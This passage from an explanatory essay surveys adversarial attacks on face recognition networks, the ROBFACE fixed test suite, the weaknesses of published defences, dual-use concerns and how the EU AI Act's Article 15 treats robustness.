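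The white-box result isn't an upper limit on the risk, because real attackers don't have to stay within a perturbation budget or use a perturbation at all. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. NIST says these included masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. US prosecutors say a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service in a $2.5 million fraud. None of these methods requires a gradient, and a white-box search for pixel noise would not have shown how well they work.

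### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack on a deployed system can fail because the camera blurred the perturbation, the liveness check rejected it, or the stand-in network used to design it was too different from the real one. In each case, the real network may still be fragile. Even if the perturbed image reaches the network and the network still identifies the face correctly, another kind of change to the image might fool it.

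For example, in a 2025 competition, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues invited teams to build face recognition systems that withstand perturbations (*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*). They computed the attacks on an ArcFace network outside the competition. The winning system blurred each image before recognition. One kind of gradient-based noise prevented a match in only 14% of attempts, which on its own would suggest a fairly robust system. But a grid of black lines prevented a match in 71% of attempts, and changing the most significant bits of pixel values did so in 82%. Goswami and colleagues had used both distortions in 2018, and neither requires knowledge of the network.

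The organisers also concluded that evasion is easier than impersonation, as one would expect, since evasion only has to move an embedding away from one person, in any direction, while impersonation has to move it close to a particular other person. Results from the two gradient methods used for both goals support this conclusion in three of the four systems. Impersonation fooled the weakest system slightly more often than evasion did, but that system could barely recognise faces even in unaltered photographs, where its error rate was 39% at the threshold that made false and missed matches equally common.

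Defences can give the same false reassurance. Tong and colleagues retrained their networks on faces with adversarial rectangles pasted over them. The retrained VGG-Face network resisted more than 70% of sticker and eyeglass attacks but was still very vulnerable to masks. For FaceNet, the same training cut the success of mask attacks from 100% to 24% but helped much less against eyeglasses and stickers. NIST describes a long history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed stronger ones. In one review, researchers bypassed 13 published defences by designing a new attack for each. Carlini's reply to the detector built on facial attributes is another example of such a failure.

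### A fixed set of test images

Most of these tests require a new search for every network. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) introduces ROBFACE, a fixed collection of altered faces that tend to fool many networks. Because the search is done in advance, a tester can run a system on the collection and count the correct decisions without needing its gradients or weights.

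Zhang and Sun built it as follows:

1. They took 6,000 pairs of photographs and altered one image in each, using the gradients of a single network. They kept up to about 100 versions per pair, ranging from nearly harmless to very harmful. For glasses, this gave about 600,000 candidates.
2. They ran a white-box search on five networks to measure how robust each one was to the same kind of change.
3. They selected a small subset of the candidates on which the five networks' scores lined up with those measurements. For glasses, 2,334 candidates remained.

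The finished suite has 26,336 samples covering eight kinds of change: noise under two different limits, glasses, masks, lighting, lens distortion, age and pose. Across nine networks, including the five used for selection, its scores correlated with the white-box search results at 0.90 to 0.99. Testing one kind of change took an average of 14 seconds to just under three minutes, depending on the network, compared with 19 minutes to almost four hours for the white-box search. Each part of the suite took about ten hours of computing to prepare, but this only had to be done once.

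The correlation depends heavily on the selection step. It fell from 0.90 to 0.19 when randomly altered glasses replaced the computed candidates. It fell to 0.54 when the selection aimed only for a high correlation and no longer favoured images that fool many networks and separate strong networks from weak ones. In that version, the correlation was perfect for the five networks used for selection but −0.83 for the others, so the suite ranked those others in nearly reverse order.

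A high correlation means that the suite ranks the networks correctly and gets the relative gaps between them right, but its scores can still be wrong. If a white-box search left three networks with robust accuracies of 50%, 30% and 10%, and the suite gave them 90%, 80% and 70%, the correlation would be a perfect 1. For lighting, the correlation was 0.99 despite a visible gap between the two sets of scores. The suite can therefore help a developer choose between two versions of a network, but it doesn't measure the share of faces on which an adversarial search would make the network fail. The evidence on new networks is also limited, because only a few of the nine were left out of the selection.

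A developer could also train a network on the suite itself. When Zhang and Sun did this deliberately, one network's score for glasses rose from 0 to 0.98, then fell to 0.52 on a new selection of images. They attribute the remaining improvement to a real gain in robustness, because training on perturbed images is a known defence. But they made the new selection by rerunning the last step with a different random seed, so the new images come from the same pool of candidates. Part of the gain may be familiarity with that pool. A white-box search on the retrained network would show whether it is.

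As a diagnostic tool, the suite shows which kinds of change a network handles badly. A network's robustness can differ sharply between them. One network was among the most robust to changes of pose and among the least robust to glasses. The suite doesn't show why a network handles a change badly, and it needs a system that accepts image files, so a tester can't run it directly on a door scanner that only accepts a live face.

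### The same methods for different purposes

Researchers used LOTS to produce false matches in 2016 and, with little change to its update rule, to explain matches ten years later. Attack research also draws on diagnosis. Li and Shao wanted to make attacks that transfer better, so they studied which features networks respond to. The masks that Borsukiewicz and colleagues computed could help a developer make a network rely less on a few areas of the face, but they could also help someone decide which areas to cover.

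Privacy tools make the overlap harder to judge. Technically, protecting a photograph with DiffPrivate is an evasion attack on a face recognition network. The algorithm is the same whether the user is avoiding a stalker or a lawful police search, so any moral difference depends on who uses it and against whom.

Kilany and Mahfouz give the usual argument for publishing such work: developers have to break a network before they can retrain it to resist the same attack. That argument is strongest for findings about patterns of error. A developer who reads that sunglasses cause far more missed matches for East Asian women than for Black men learns what to fix, while an attacker learns little that a few trials with sunglasses wouldn't show. The argument is weakest for a finished perturbation that fools a named product, because an attacker can use it immediately and it may explain almost nothing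 about the network.

ROBFACE falls somewhere between diagnosis and attack. It is a published set of images chosen because they fool many networks. Each image alters a particular photograph from a research collection, so an attacker can't use it directly to disguise anyone else. The code that generates the images is easier to misuse, but other researchers need it to check the results.

### What the rules require

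Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It treats resilience to errors and faults separately from resilience to attacks. The attacks it lists include adversarial examples, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and it requires measures against them "where appropriate". The Article thus seems to class a network's failure in harsh lighting as a robustness problem and its failure on computed noise as a cybersecurity problem, although a single weakness could cause both.

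The article instructs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't name a test, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

Much face recognition falls outside the article. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, which the European Commission's *Recital 17* page describes as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. This excludes checking that a person is who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page classes searching a database for a burglar's face from a security camera as high-risk, but not unlocking a phone, logging in to a bank or controlling access to a building. The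 rule on adversarial examples therefore covers systems that people mostly want to evade but leaves out many that an impostor would most want to fool, though other laws may still apply to those.

As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A system already on the market by the relevant date only has to comply if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a police force could use an older face search system until then without meeting Article 15.

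In the United States, NIST's taxonomy offers terminology and guidance but doesn't require testing. NIST also runs the evaluations that vendors cite for accuracy. These evaluations cover presentation attacks, such as holding up a photograph, but Tremoço and colleagues note that the evaluations don't explicitly address adversarial machine learning. A high rank therefore doesn't show how a system would respond to a computed perturbation.

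A suite like ROBFACE could be part of the benchmark that Article 15 calls for, because an outside body could run it without seeing a company's weights. But developers could train their networks on the test images if those were public, so a regulator would need to keep the images secret, draw them from a fresh pool each time, and check some results with a white-box search.
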